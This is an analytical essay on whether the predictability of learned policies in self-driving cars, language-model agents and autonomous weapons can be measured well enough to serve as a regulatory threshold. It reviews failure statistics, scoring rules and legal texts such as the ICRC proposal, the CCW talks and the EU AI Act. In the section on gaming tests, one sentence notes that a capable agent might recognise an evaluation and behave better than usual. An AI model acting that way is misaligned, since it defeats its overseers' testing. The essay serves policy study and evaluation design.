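# Can the predictability of a learned policy be measured well enough to regulate on it?

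## Learned policies and what a regulatory threshold requires

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions or outputs that a system acquires by training on data or reward, rather than one a programmer wrote. Learned policies now steer cars, operate software tools and answer customers. Because nobody wrote the rule, nobody can look it up to find out what the system will do, and some proposals would ban or restrict AI systems for that reason. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To enforce such a ban or restriction, a regulator needs a defined test that an inspector can run on a particular system, with a pass or fail result that holds up when the manufacturer disputes it.

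### A car and an agent

Carmakers are moving from hand-written driving rules to networks that map raw sensor input to a path or a steering command; *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Rivian's and Nvidia's versions. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system without showing it any human driving to copy. They first trained a network in a simulator where it controlled every road user. At each step, the network received a description of the nearby road and traffic and output a probability for each action in a fixed set. Training adjusted those probabilities using a reward score that added up terms such as reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, comfort, lane-keeping and obeying traffic rules. This training covered 2.4 billion simulated kilometres and took 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. The team then froze the network and trained a second part to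 supply its input from camera images.

Training produces a file of numbers. The driving policy of a similar controller, *DriveZero* (2026), has 5.7 million of them, which is small by current standards. The reward is the closest thing to a statement of what the car should do, and it is a weighted sum that trades comfort against collisions. Xiong and colleagues varied the weights at random from one simulated driver to the next so that a single network would cover a range of driving styles.

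The other example is a language-model agent, which is a language model with tools that let it search, edit files, send messages or change a database. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes such an agent as a function π: H → Δ(A). H is the set of possible histories (everything the agent has seen and done so far), A is the set of actions, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over those actions. The formula fits the car just as well, but the car chooses from a short list of actions, while the agent's actions are mostly pieces of text, and there is no practical limit to what a computer can be instructed to do through text.

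The policy gives probabilities for actions, and software often picks the next action at random according to them, so the same situation can end differently on different runs.

### Why nobody can check the code against a specification

Aviation has a strict standard for checking software, DO-178C. It requires each requirement to be traceable to the code that implements it, the test cases for that code and the test results, and it forbids code that serves no requirement. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why learned models can't be traced this way. Their parameters come from example data and correspond to no requirement. There are often millions of parameters, different inputs use different subsets of them, and a human reader can't interpret the intermediate layers. An inspector could read the short program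 that multiplies the numbers together and find no faults, but still not know how the policy would drive.

The same problem affects repair. Wiesbrock (2026) observes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the error can't be traced to a particular place in the code, so there is no line to fix.

The car and the agent lack a specification in different senses. For the car, someone can write the requirement at the level of the road, such as not hitting pedestrians. Nobody can write that requirement at the level where the network works, which would mean listing the patterns of pixels that make up a pedestrian. A general-purpose agent lacks even the top-level requirement. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that such systems have no single task to verify them against, and that nobody expects them to succeed on every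 input. An operator can still prohibit specific actions, such as deleting the production database or sending out personal data, and people can count the violations.

So the inspector is left with counting what the system does.

### Counting failures

A count means little unless we know which situations it covers. A system's operating distribution is the mix of situations and inputs it meets in real use, with their frequencies. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 percent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct for their test sets. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the figure is 90.7 percent. The variation is far larger on roads. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes benchmarks for human drivers, adjusted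 to the areas where its cars run, which are 2.03 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco.

The failure criterion is the stated rule that decides whether an output or run counts as a failure, and the measured failure rate depends on it. Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 (Waymo has since reported more than 270 million, to the end of June). Over the 220.6 million miles, they were in 0.71 crashes per million miles counting crashes with any reported injury, 0.30 counting those in which an airbag deployed, and about 0.01 counting those in which someone was seriously injured or killed.

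People disagree about what counts as success for an agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if it came from invalid reasoning, and counts it as a success when a system notices that it can't handle a task and hands over to a human. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

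The judge is the person, program or model that applies the criterion. For Waymo's serious-injury figure, the judge is in effect a police officer, who records an injury as "incapacitating" or fatal. If Waymo can't get the police report in time, it lists the case as unknown. Agents produce far too much output for people to check this way, so *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check each run for broken constraints. That judge is also a learned policy, and it makes errors too. If an agent does something forbidden once in 10,000 runs and the judge wrongly flags one good run in a hundred, 10,000 runs will produce about a hundred false alarms for one real failure.

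The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, mile, query or task under a stated operating distribution. Waymo's serious-injury figures work out to three crashes in 220.6 million miles, an estimated failure rate of 0.014 per million miles.

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a given occasion when it has to act. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend it for safety systems that sit idle until something else goes wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. They use a failure rate for systems that are in control all the time. If an emergency brake should fire on 5,000 occasions and fails on two, its estimated probability of failure on demand is 2/5,000, or 0.0004. For an agent, the "demand" might be a user asking for something forbidden.

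Converting between a failure probability per demand and a failure rate per mile requires knowing how often demands occur. If a car needs its emergency brake once every 10,000 miles, there are 100 demands per million miles. At a failure probability of 0.0004 per demand, that gives an average of 0.04 missed brakings per million miles. In a city where the brake is needed ten times as often, the average rises to 0.4.

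### An estimate and a bound

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 51.8 million miles in Los Angeles, 15.8 million in Austin and 5.4 million in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash. The estimated failure rate is therefore zero in all three cities. These estimates don't show that the cars are equally safe in all three, or that they will never hurt anyone.

A confidence bound is a limit on the failure rate, stated with the confidence that the test data support. For a clean record, one finds it by asking how high the true rate could be before the record became hard to believe. Using the 95 percent level and treating crashes as independent events at a constant rate, the arithmetic goes like this:

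| City | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes | Estimate per million miles | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

If the true rate in Los Angeles were above 0.06, there would have been at least a 95 percent chance of one or more crashes by now. That puts the cars' rate there well below the human benchmark. The Austin data don't quite show this. The Atlanta data show very little, since average human drivers would have had about a 29 percent chance of driving the same 5.4 million miles without such a crash.

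A rule that limits the estimate favours the developer who tests least, because a short test usually turns up no rare failures. A rule that limits the bound requires whoever wants the certificate to collect the miles, which is presumably what a regulator would want. Working out how many miles that takes for very rare failures is a harder problem.

### What makes a threshold operational

To serve as a regulatory threshold, a measure of predictability has to meet five conditions. The rule has to define the quantity being measured, and the test procedure has to be repeatable. The regulator has to know how likely the test is to pass a bad system or fail a good one. The result has to be hard to game, and somebody has to be able to afford the test.

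Current law mostly does not define the quantity. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found no numerical level of acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST or the Council of Europe's AI convention. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) tries to derive a required pass rate from the EU Act's phrase "appropriate levels". The rate is the higher of two figures: a floor taken from a published benchmark or standard, and the robustness that the provider claimed in its documentation, less a declared tolerance. This requirement can be checked, but a provider can reduce it as far as the floor by claiming less robustness. The requirement therefore depends mostly on the floor, which somebody still has to choose.

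Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, which is a value judgement. A statistical test then establishes whether a system complies. Separating these two steps seems right. Their worked example, an automatic emergency brake, shows how easily the definition of failure probability can change between them. They set the limit at one failure per billion operating hours, but the test yields a probability per disturbed camera image, and a camera takes many thousands of images an hour. The test also starts only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it doesn't count a pedestrian whom the network misses in plain view.

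An evaluation is repeatable if it reaches the same verdict each time, even though the system may answer differently. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) fixes and records the operating environment, the criteria and their weights before testing starts, so that another laboratory can rerun the evaluation without using the same prompts. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which trivial changes to the form of a prompt switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Two laboratories that each chose their own phrasing could easily reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

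Any test on a sample will sometimes give the wrong answer, and manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling to manage this. An inspector checks some items from a batch and rejects the batch if too many are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. To fix both risks, a rule must specify a level of performance that should pass and a lower level that should fail. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US defence testing, gives an example in which a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time should pass and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time should fail. Keeping each risk to 10 percent takes 86 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed.

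Laws tend to set a single threshold, and Truett shows that testing against it can reject systems that comfortably exceed it. Suppose the law requires a 90 percent success rate, the budget covers 50 trials, and the regulator wants at most a 10 percent chance of passing a system that falls just short. The test can then allow only one failure. A system that succeeds 95 percent of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but it would pass only 28 percent of the time.

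A vendor can game a test without changing the system. In Wiesbrock's example, a vendor who can choose the test mix gains eight percentage points by including more cats. The more familiar method is to train on the test. To prevent this, Durand and colleagues propose a certification set that a separate team holds and the developers never see, with version records to show that none of it leaked into development. A rule for capable agents also has to account for a model that recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

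The number of tests needed rises steeply as the standard gets stricter. When Truett raises the failing performance from 80 to 85 percent, halving the gap between passing and failing performance, the number of trials rises from 86 to 288. Rare failures require far more tests. The inequality that Levy and Perl use to bound their error would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ test images to reach a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, and sharper methods would still need billions. Pan and colleagues also want the affected parts retested whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, which for a commercial agent may be every few weeks.

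### Measuring predictability and regulating it

All of this concerns whether anyone can measure a property well enough to enforce a limit on it, not whether predictability is the right property to limit.

There is a decent case for regulating on predictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5 percent. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog, and two others fail in no obvious pattern. The owner of the fog-sensitive car can avoid driving it in fog, but the owner of a car with scattered failures can't tell when to avoid driving. The paper also notes that people often want outputs they could not have foreseen, since novelty is part of the reason for using a generative model, but they still need to foresee whether the output will be acceptable.

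The argument against regulating on predictability is that a forecast protects people only if someone acts on it. A car that crashes whenever there is fog is highly predictable. A law against unpredictable vehicles would allow it in a foggy city, while a limit on the failure rate, measured in that city's weather, would ban it.

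## Legal texts and proposals that turn on unpredictability

The clearest attempt to ban machines for being unpredictable concerns weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" predict. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after a person switches it on. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It need not contain any AI. Landmines fit the definition, and so do some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles.

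### The wording of the proposed ban

In his May 2021 speech *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, asked states to prohibit "unpredictable autonomous weapons", notably because of their indiscriminate effects. The written position released with the speech defined these as weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC gives the full legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it published in October 2025 and later reissued with an executive summary.

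The body of the reissued paper recommends banning weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", but the executive summary has "functioning and effects" instead of "effects", and "or" instead of "and" before "explained". This is probably just loose drafting, but it could affect whether a weapon is banned. For example, a missile's learned classifier might pick out the right type of radar in 9,990 of 10,000 trials, while no engineer can explain the ten misses. If people must be able to understand, predict and explain the weapon, the missing explanation is enough to ban it. With "or", the ban is most naturally read as covering only weapons that fail all three tests, so it would not cover this missile.

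A weapon's "functioning" can also be predictable when its "effects" are not. A landmine functions predictably, since it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, but its effects depend on who steps on it over the next twenty years. Maurer gave the example of a weapon whose sensor responds to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports, and which starts striking every bus over a wide area. That weapon might behave identically every time, in which case an inspector who tested only for consistency would pass it.

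### From indiscriminate to unpredictable

Customary law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this ban covers unpredictable weapons. To direct a weapon at something, the user has to know what will set it off. A user who can't understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do doesn't know this, so using it is "tantamount to blind firing". The user also can't control its effects. The ICRC concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature and already prohibited. The worry is greatest for weapons that go on learning after an attack has begun, because they may apply force in circumstances that the user did not foresee.

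Whether a weapon is banned as indiscriminate depends on all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A separate rule bans indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that is lawful to use at sea may still be unlawful to use in a city.

Much of this argument rests on things engineers can measure. The ICRC says a weapon's performance depends on four factors: whether the target profile describes military objectives, how accurately the sensor detects its target, how reliably the software or fuse turns a detection into a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. Engineers could measure a failure rate for at least the last three on a test range.

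The ICRC makes a different argument about swarms, which may behave in ways that no single member was designed for. It says predictions about such systems have to rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". It finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate a swarm's effects on that basis, and concludes that these weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature.

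Taken literally, this argument would make any test insufficient, because testing yields only probabilities, whether for a swarm or an artillery shell. Gunners lawfully fire shells knowing only roughly where each one will land. The argument is stronger if it emphasizes "anticipated". A probability measured on anticipated inputs holds only while the inputs stay as anticipated, and an enemy has good reason to change them. The ICRC itself lists hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. In effect, the enemy chooses part of the operating distribution. That is a serious objection to relying on a particular test result, but not to using probabilities in general.

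### What "sufficiently" leaves open

"Sufficiently" could in principle be defined by a number. Suppose a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds a target, mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If 20 civilian vehicles pass beneath it, and the mistakes are independent, it has a 2 percent chance of attacking at least one. If 300 pass, the chance is 26 percent, even though the weapon and its error rate are the same. Somebody has to decide whether either figure is acceptable, and the ICRC doesn't give a limit.

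Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC says commanders must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers them. This is stricter than any numerical threshold. No amount of testing can show that an error rate is zero, just as Waymo's clean record in Los Angeles could not. To reduce what can go wrong, the ICRC proposes limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and using the weapons only where there are no civilians. In the example, such limits would cut the 300 vehicles to 20, or to none, without any improvement to the weapon. The limits are also much easier to check than predictability.

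It is also unclear who must be able to make the prediction. The ICRC mentions both the official who reviews a weapon before a state adopts it and the person who uses it. A reviewer with a simulator and a year of test logs may foresee a failure that a lieutenant in the field could not.

The failure criterion can also depend on how a target is being used at the time. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning and a protected object in the afternoon, but it looks the same to a sensor both times. This is one reason the ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This restriction would also make testing easier, because the judge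 could score a strike on a tank without knowing what the tank had been doing that day.

At present, the state that wants a weapon usually judges whether it is lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that a reviewer can't do this unless the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable, and that a state must repeat the review if learning changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. But it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) also found that it is not straightforward to identify which designs the ban on indiscriminate attacks rules out. One difficulty is deciding what a "specific military objective" means for a weapon that works from a pre-programmed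 target profile.

### The Geneva talks

States negotiate over these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they assigned a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

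GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the group took into its March 2026 session, did not use the word "predictable". It prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. They should also stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission, and should test it, including in realistic simulations. The draft set no numerical thresholds for these requirements. The phrase "in the circumstances of their use" helps a tester by limiting the assessment to a particular kind of operation, because a tester can describe the operating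 distribution of one operation better than that of every war in which the weapon might be used.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the group to restore language on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also warned that realistic simulations can indicate how weapons will behave only when the weapons are simpler and deterministic. That seems too strong, because a simulator can produce a failure rate for a complex learned policy, and developers of self-driving cars rely on such rates. However, the rate may not hold outside the simulator.

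The July draft restored the four terms. According to the ICRC, it required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable", and that states test in realistic and variable environments. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions.

On 3 September the chair, a Dutch diplomat, presented a revised text and explained the changes, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations had objected that one paragraph contained terms that were not agreed terms in the law of armed conflict and had no shared interpretation. These were very likely the four terms on predictability. The chair kept the paragraph because many other delegations attached great importance to it, and added wording on what the terms required. The chair also noted that understanding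 is difficult to ensure, so the new text required only that it be possible to understand the matter in question. This makes a failure harder to prove, because an inspector would have to show that a weapon's operators could not have understood it, rather than only that they don't.

The UK's delegate expected the text to prompt discussions in legal and technical forums about what its principles mean. Such discussion of predictability has hardly begun.

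The group adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was enough to start negotiations on.

A more basic problem is that the report's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves unclear what an inspector should test. The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that in a military network, one sensor may find a target, another part of the network may confirm it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with circumstances. It may be impossible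 to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. An inspector who has tested a missile launcher with one radar knows little about how it will perform when the network connects it to another.

### What the Review Conference decided

The next decision lay with the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's midpoint.

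*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night of the talks, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so the mandate doesn't call for a ban on any weapons, including unpredictable ones. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that it left open whether any future measures would be binding.

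Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. This position is compatible with the ICRC's own reasoning, because if the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers unpredictable ones, a state can accept the ICRC's conclusion and still refuse a treaty. The ICRC replies that states interpret existing law differently and that a treaty would give them a common understanding. That is a good argument for a treaty that defines its terms, but one that only repeated "sufficiently" would leave the same disagreement unresolved.

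### The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets design and testing requirements for autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit unpredictable ones. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and testing must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon should complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. It should also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". Senior officials have to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

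The directive is more useful to an inspector than the Geneva texts are. It defines an unintended engagement as, roughly, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to target, and a tester can count such engagements on a range. It also refers to an adapting adversary, so the test has to include somebody trying to fool the weapon, which addresses part of the ICRC's concern about anticipated inputs.

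The directive's requirement to "minimize" the probability of unintended engagements means reaching the lowest achievable probability, but the directive doesn't set a rate above which a weapon fails the requirement. One program office could stop at one unintended engagement in 100 trials and another at one in 10,000, and both could say that they had minimised the probability within their budgets.

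### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-approval law. Article 15 covers other high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

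This comes closer to a measurable requirement than anything from Geneva, because a provider has to commit to a metric and a figure that others can check. But the provider chooses the figure, and the Act doesn't say what level is appropriate.

"Consistently" is also weaker than it sounds, because it applies to the level of performance over the system's life. A screening program that wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants every month is consistent in this sense, even if it rejects different people each time it runs on the same applications.

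Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A number for "appropriate" would have to come from those standards or from a court.

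### The American frontier bills

The US Congress has been considering a different kind of rule for the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

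Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it gives regulators no threshold to test models against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. For approval to be testable, a regulator that can refuse a model for being "dangerous" will need to specify which behaviour, at what frequency, makes a model dangerous.

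The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes nearest to a behavioural criterion. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court can establish that an agent deleted a stranger's files and that the developer did not intend it, without knowing how often this happens. This avoids the measurement problem, but liability applies only after harm has occurred. To estimate its likely liability in advance, a developer would still need to estimate the failure rate. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which should make it harder for a company to choose flattering tests, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and a model can become more capable without becoming less predictable. Compute thresholds, which other AI laws use to decide which models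 they cover, are easy to check but measure training rather than behaviour.

### Scoring the texts

The columns below are the five conditions for an operational threshold. The last row is an older weapons rule, for comparison.

| Text | Defined quantity | Repeatable test | Known error rates | Hard to game | Affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | No | No | No | No, states review their own weapons | Unclear without a test |
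| Geneva drafts, 2025–26 | No | Partly, testing but no procedure | No | No, states test their own weapons | Unclear |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Partly, a failure but no rate | Partly | No | Partly, the buyer oversees testing | Yes, as no amount is set |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Partly, a metric but no level | Partly, left to standards | No | No, the provider picks the figure | Yes |
| US frontier bills | Largely left to a regulator | Left to a regulator | Not yet | Partly, with outside evaluators | Unclear |
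| CCW mine protocol, 1996 | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly | Yes |

The mine protocol is part of the same convention whose parties have failed to agree on autonomous weapons. It sets numerical limits on the probability of failure for, among other things, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. At most 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. To support the second figure with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 mines without finding a live one, which is feasible, though laborious. Such a rule is much easier to write for mines than for autonomous weapons because a mine only has to stop working. People can agree on whether it has stopped, and its location hardly matters apart from the weather there.

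Most states decided within a year or so that this was not good enough, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines outright, whatever their failure rate. That ban depends on what sets the weapon off, which an inspector can determine from the design. Alongside its proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes a similar rule against any that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. With a learned policy, the inspector couldn't read the target profile off the design and would have to test whether the weapon reacts to people in many poses, clothes and kinds of weather. That test is still far better defined than asking whether anybody can sufficiently predict what the weapon will do.

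## What "predictable" can mean

The ICRC asks for weapons whose effects people can understand, predict and explain, and most other legal texts that rely on predictability don't define it. The word can refer to at least four properties, each with its own measure. A system has low dispersion if it does the same thing every time. It is forecastable if somebody can say in advance what it will do. It may have a bounded rate of harmful behaviour, even if it is otherwise erratic. Or somebody may understand its mechanism, meaning how its internal workings produce its behaviour. Many systems have only some of these properties, so an inspector can't know which test to run if the law requires only that a system be "predictable".

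### Dispersion

Dispersion is how much a system's behaviour varies when the same situation recurs. For a system with a short list of possible actions, the usual measure is the entropy of its action distribution, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a. A car that brakes every time it meets a certain obstacle has an entropy of 0 bits. If it brakes 90% of the time and swerves the other 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it does each half the time, the entropy is 1 bit.

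Entropy works badly for agents that act through text, because two differently worded messages can have the same effect. Testers therefore repeat a whole task and measure how much the result varies. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated the share of successes p, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In their example, an airline's agent approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which gives a score of 0.04.

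Across 15 models, they found that this consistency was low, even with random sampling turned off wherever the provider allowed it. Rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load can still make runs differ. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model can do a task in more ways. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the 2,376 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others. If an inspector had run each combination once, the result for about a fifth of them would have depended on chance.

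A test of dispersion also has to define "the same situation". *Latent Coherence* (2026), which checks whether models' probability estimates are consistent with one another, words some questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". It then separates the scatter between wordings from any inconsistency that persists in all of them. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text could still vary widely between wordings, and its users would reasonably find it erratic.

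### Forecastability and the Brier score

Forecastability is how well a specified forecaster with specified information predicts what the system will do. The measure is the forecaster's expected score under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of a proper scoring rule to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome follows the distribution Q but announces P, and then receives a penalty that depends on P and the outcome. Let S(P, Q) be the penalty the forecaster expects. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who announces anything other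 than their real belief expects a higher penalty.

The Brier score is the simplest example. If p is the announced probability of success, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the penalty is (p − y)². The table shows the penalties for an agent that completes a task 70 percent of the time. The last column uses the plain difference between p and y instead of its square.

| Forecast | Brier penalty if the agent succeeds | Brier penalty if it fails | Expected Brier penalty | Expected plain difference |
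|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected Brier penalty is lowest for the honest forecast of 0.7. If the penalty is the plain difference instead, the forecaster does best by claiming that the agent is certain to succeed. A regulator who scored vendors' forecasts that way would give them an incentive to exaggerate.

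An honest forecaster who knows only the agent's 70 percent average still has an expected penalty of 0.21, because the average doesn't show which runs will fail. The forecaster might then learn that the agent succeeds on 95 percent of short tasks and 45 percent of long ones, and that half of the tasks are short. With that information, the expected penalty falls to about 0.15, even though the agent and its average success rate haven't changed.

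*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, builds its formal definition on this. It takes a distribution E of situations, systems and users, and a family F of forecasters, such as all simple statistical models that use at most two features of the situation. The unpredictability of the system is the lowest expected penalty that any forecaster in the family can achieve:

Q(E, F) = min over f in F of the expected value of S(f(x), v)

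Here x is the situation, system and user together, f(x) is the forecast, and v is the result. Some of the penalty comes from chance that no forecaster could remove. The rest comes from the limits of the forecasters in F, and a richer family of forecasters can reduce it.

In practice, measured predictability depends heavily on the forecaster. The paper reports attempts to predict which agents would succeed at navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics competition. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast gave 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176. A model that also used three features of the task, such as the size of the reward and its distance, reached 0.154. A legal limit of 0.2 on the Brier score would therefore have passed or failed the same agents depending on the forecaster.

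The result v in the definition also represents only what the paper calls validity, not the system's full behaviour. Validity measures whether the outcome was acceptable, for example whether a car reached its destination safely.

### Predictable failure

Under this definition, a system that always fails and one that never fails both have zero unpredictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this and treats performance and predictability as separate goals that a designer has to balance. In the navigation competition, for example, an agent called Sparklemotion was more accurate than another, Juohmaru, but much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that a user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

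An operator can combine the goals by finding the conditions in which a system is both good and predictable. The paper defines a validity envelope as the largest part of the distribution in which average performance is at least ω and the forecaster's expected penalty is at most σ. The operator uses the system only within that envelope. In an older experiment with four versions of GPT-3, researchers trained a small model to predict which data-formatting tasks the language models would get wrong. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1 percent avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost 1.5 percent of the correct answers. The success rate rose from 55.2 percent on all tasks to 69.2 percent on those that remained.

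A forecaster can also score well while knowing almost nothing, and one of the paper's examples is wrong because it leaves this out. In the example, a program sends customer complaints to one of five departments at random. The paper defines the program's predictability as the chance that the best forecaster correctly says whether the program will be right, and puts it at 0.20. But a forecaster who always says "wrong" would be correct 80 percent of the time.

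The same effect makes the Brier score nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 runs, and nobody can predict which run it will be. A forecaster who knows only the failure rate, and so predicts a probability of 0.0001 every time, has an expected penalty of about 0.0001, which looks much better than the 0.154 from the navigation tasks.

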